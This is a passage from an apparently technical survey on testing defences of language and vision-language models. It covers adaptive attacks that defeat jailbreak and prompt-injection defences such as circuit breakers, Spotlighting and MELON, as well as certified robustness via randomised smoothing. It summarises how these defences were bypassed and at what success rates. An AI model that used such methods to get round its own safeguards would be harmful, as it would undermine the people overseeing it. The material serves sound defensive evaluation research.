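Some test results suggest masking: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, an attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access, a larger budget fails to raise the success rate, or an attack with no limit on the pixels sometimes fails. The trial of diffusion cleaning on MiniGPT-4 produced a result of this kind. After light cleaning, the 64/255 image caused fewer toxic outputs than the 16/255 image. A search aimed at the cleaned model should do at least as well with the larger budget, so the trial provides little evidence about images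 computed to survive cleaning.

A defence can mask gradients without showing any of these signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as a conclusive test, particularly for defences that add random noise.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 defences they examined. The researchers who proposed these defences had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have worked against all 13, and they concluded that adaptive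 testing cannot be automated. Most of the 13 defences turned out to add no robustness, though Tramèr and colleagues did not dismiss the ideas behind them.

### Re-tests of language-model defences

Circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal states behind a harmful answer, were re-tested in a similar way. In the original evaluation, attacks on the input vectors of text models succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3. The attacker could change those vectors without limit, so such low rates suggested that the search was weak. Schwinn and Geisler improved the search and reached 57.2% and 51.7%. The rates rose to 100% on both models when they also generated 20 answers to each request during the search and counted the attack as a success if any answer was harmful. About half of the total increase therefore came from the extra answers.

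The same attack reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so it cannot show whether circuit breakers make a model safer. The attack also requires control over a model's input vectors, which attackers have only when they run the model themselves. Schwinn and Geisler recommend it mainly as a sanity check on claims of high robustness. They did not test the version of circuit breakers for images.

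Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, provide stronger evidence about realistic attacks. Their attacks on circuit breakers succeeded 100% of the time using only text, which any user could send. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page). The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The table shows three defences against prompt injection for which the paper gives both rates, in percent.

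| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text, so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions | About 1 | Above 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | About 1 | Above 95 |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 2 | 96 |

Separate detectors did little better. The most resistant of the four, PIGuard, still let through 71% of attacks. Another defence, MELON, runs the model twice and compares its actions. Attackers who searched persistently succeeded against it 76% of the time even without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time when they did know.

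Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, the participants together broke every defence, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the humans, because one success by anyone counted for the whole group.

All 12 defences were for text, and the tests differed too much to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues used a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much computing an attack would need. They still consider detectors useful against unskilled attackers. Their results do not carry over directly to images, but image defences may be easier to test well, because they describe their automated text attacks as less reliable than projected gradient descent is on images.

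### Tests of image defences

The test of FARE, a robust encoder, was one of the more informative ones because Schlarmann and colleagues computed new jailbreak images for it. They measured a modest benefit, but one that does not depend on the attacker using old images. The image test of circuit breakers was less informative because its attack was not designed to cause what that defence is meant to prevent.

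In *VLMShield*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran an adaptive test of their own detector, a small network that classifies requests using CLIP's representations of the image and text. They report that at most 1.41% of adaptive attacks succeeded and that the detector accepted at least 96.33% of harmless prompts. The result is promising, but the designers of a defence are not its most reliable testers, as the 13 failures in 2020 showed. The detector may also have partly learned to tell its training collections apart, because the harmless examples came from two collections of image descriptions and the harmful ones from a collection of jailbreaks. Qi, Tang and colleagues argue against this because they found that the detector's features also separated harmful from harmless prompts across other datasets.

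A standard attack can rank defences misleadingly. Fu and Zhang compared defences for CLIP at a perturbation budget of 1/255. One defence, COLA, adjusts the image's vectors without retraining the encoder. Averaged over nine datasets, it classified 46.2% of attacked images correctly, about twice as many as the best of the encoders trained on perturbed images. It was also slightly more accurate on clean images than the original CLIP. But Fu and Zhang do not specify whether the attack's gradients passed through COLA's adjustment. If the gradients did not, the attack targeted the trained encoders directly but not COLA, and an adaptive attack could reverse the ranking.

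For AI agents that browse the web, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes earlier adaptive tests as limited in scope. In its test, an attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and revise the attack separately for each defence. The attacks use pop-ups with readable but deceptive instructions, not changes to pixel values, so they test a different weakness.

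### A guarantee for a two-class decision

An adaptive test can show only that certain attacks failed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter a decision. The method that has scaled best to large models is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can change the image without changing that label. For two classes, the radius is

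R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, as z did in the formula for the refusal threshold. R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

The proof relies on the fact that changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the move is short compared with the width of the cloud, most of the cloud stays where it was. In the worst case, the winning label's share falls to

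Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ converts the distance back into a share. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.32. A change of length 0.2 could lower the share to 68% at worst, which is still a majority. A change of length 0.32 could lower it to 50%, where the guarantee ends.

This is a very short distance for an image. A change of 8/255 in each of the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image has a length of

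√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2

or about 38 times the radius. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.32 is about a fifth of one brightness step per value, less than an ordinary image file can record. The guarantee allows larger changes if they affect few pixels. A length of 1, for example, corresponds to a change of about 25 steps in 100 pixels.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3 they certified only 12%, and accuracy without an attack had fallen from 67% to 44%. A radius of 12.2 with p = 0.9 would need σ to be about 9.5, which is enough noise to hide any picture. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible if p is all that is known about the classifier, so better mathematics alone would not help. A particular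 classifier may well resist larger changes, but this method cannot prove that it does.

The formula is proved, but p has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies. If 90 of 100 copies get the same label, p is at least about 0.78 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of only 0.19. With 9,000 of 10,000 copies, the lower limit is 0.89 and the radius is 0.31. A certificate relies on this estimate, so it has a small, known chance of being wrong. Each certificate covers one image and applies to the majority vote, not the original classifier.

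### From labels to sentences

A vision-language model can write the same answer in different words. If each wording counted as a separate class, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible classes for answers of 100 tokens. Noisy copies of one photograph might produce both "a dog is asleep" and "the dog is sleeping", leaving no answer with a majority.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this by having another language model sort the answers into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless. They applied the method to LLaVA-1.6, using the harmful requests from the jailbreak study by Qi, Henderson and colleagues. The average radius with 100 noisy copies was about half the average with 10,000. On four data-centre GPUs, processing 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and processing 1,000 took about 38 seconds.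 For one of the requests they show, the method could not certify a harmless result because the model gave harmful answers to most of the noisy copies.

Seferis and colleagues describe this as a provable defence against recent attacks, but the certified radius is too small to cover many of them. With their noise level of σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, the largest radius they could certify is about 1.6, even if every answer is harmless. Changing every pixel value in a 224 × 224 image by 16/255 moves the image a distance of about 24. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to individual answers. If 90% of the answers are harmless, a system that returns one at random without checking it will give a harmful answer one time in ten.

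The judge can make mistakes too. Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius remains valid if the judge is wrong less than half the time, but their proof assumes that it is as likely to misjudge a harmful answer as a harmless one. If 60% of answers are harmless, and the judge misses a fifth of the harmful ones but never flags a harmless one, it will count 68% as harmless. The calculated radius will then be almost twice the correct one.

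Smoothing suits guard models better because they already produce a label. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certified the decisions of one such model, LLaVA-Guard, against attackers who change both the image and the text. Separate guarantees for image and text are not enough, because an attacker could stay within both limits and still change the joint decision. The average certified radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token to the text.

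That radius is much longer than 0.32 mainly because Delattre and colleagues use a different decision rule. Their guard flags an input if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe, instead of more than half. With a threshold of τ, the radius for changes to the image alone is

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

If σ = 1 and half the copies look unsafe, R is 0 under the majority rule but about 3.9 under the researchers' rule. In their own adaptive test on 20 examples, the attacker got about 74% of the noisy copies labelled safe. This was far below the 99.995% needed to defeat their guard, but it would have been enough to defeat one that used a majority vote.

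Such a low threshold risks false alarms, because a single "unsafe" verdict among 10,000 copies is enough to put the estimated share above it. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing makes the guard less accurate on ordinary inputs. The average radius was calculated from only 100 examples, each of which at least one of the compared methods could certify. Certifying one input took about 500 seconds on a data-centre GPU, which is far too long for a live filter.

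A defence can also certify the encoder instead of the answer. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the encoder's vectors for the clean and the altered image. This is enough to certify a task that depends only on cosine similarity, such as matching an image to a list of labels. It does not certify a written answer, because a small change in the vectors could still change what the language model writes. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that current guarantees suit encoders best and do not cover most attacks on a model's instructions and safety training.

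### The Retention Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Retention Score*, offer a cheaper measure of how well a model resists jailbreaks. A diffusion model generates variations of an image, the vision-language model answers a set of prompts about each one, and a judge estimates the probability that each answer is toxic. The score for images is

√(π/2) × average of max(0, P(non-toxic) − P(toxic))

If every answer has a 90% chance of being non-toxic, the score is 1.25 × 0.8 ≈ 1.0. Li, Chen and Ho present a theorem that no change to the image shorter than this score can make the answer toxic. But the theorem applies only as the number of generated images approaches infinity. A score from a finite number of images is an estimate and, unlike the certificates of Cohen and colleagues, includes no allowance for sampling error. The result also depends on the image generator and the judge.

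Even a perfect model could score only 1.25, about a tenth of the length of a change of 8/255 throughout a 224 × 224 image. Because the score is an average, a model can score highly and still have almost no margin of safety on a particular prompt.

The score may be more useful for comparing models. It needs no gradients, takes up to 30 times less computation than running attacks, and works on models that outsiders can only query. For Gemini Pro Vision, it changed in line with the strictness of the safety settings, and GPT-4V scored about the same as Gemini on its medium setting. The score also ranked three open models in the same order as their resistance to an attack, but two unrelated rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

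### What a convincing test reports

A test of a defence should specify what the attacker knew and could do, including whether they had the weights of the model and of any filter, knew how the defence worked, and could see its verdicts. Athalye and colleagues gave the attacker everything except the outcome of random choices the defence made while running. A developer who expects weaker attackers can test against those too, but should not present the result as evidence of robustness to an informed attacker.

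The attacker's budget covers computing time and the number of attempts as well as the size of the pixel changes. Testing at several pixel limits is more informative than testing at one, because it can reveal that the attack's search is failing. If an attack with no pixel limit does not succeed nearly every time, the tester should improve the attack before crediting the defence.

The attacker also needs to compute new images for the defended system, with an objective chosen to defeat that defence. Reusing HADES images or running a standard attack on the undefended model does not meet this condition. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to try to break their own defences by hand and to publish the code so others can try.

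A model that refuses everything would pass all of these attack tests, so false refusals matter as much as the attack success rate. The best way to measure false refusals is to send harmless requests that sound risky, both with and without images. Loss of ability needs equally specific tests, because a general score can miss it. For example, the FARE encoder hardly changed LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on ScienceQA but made the model much worse at reading text in images.
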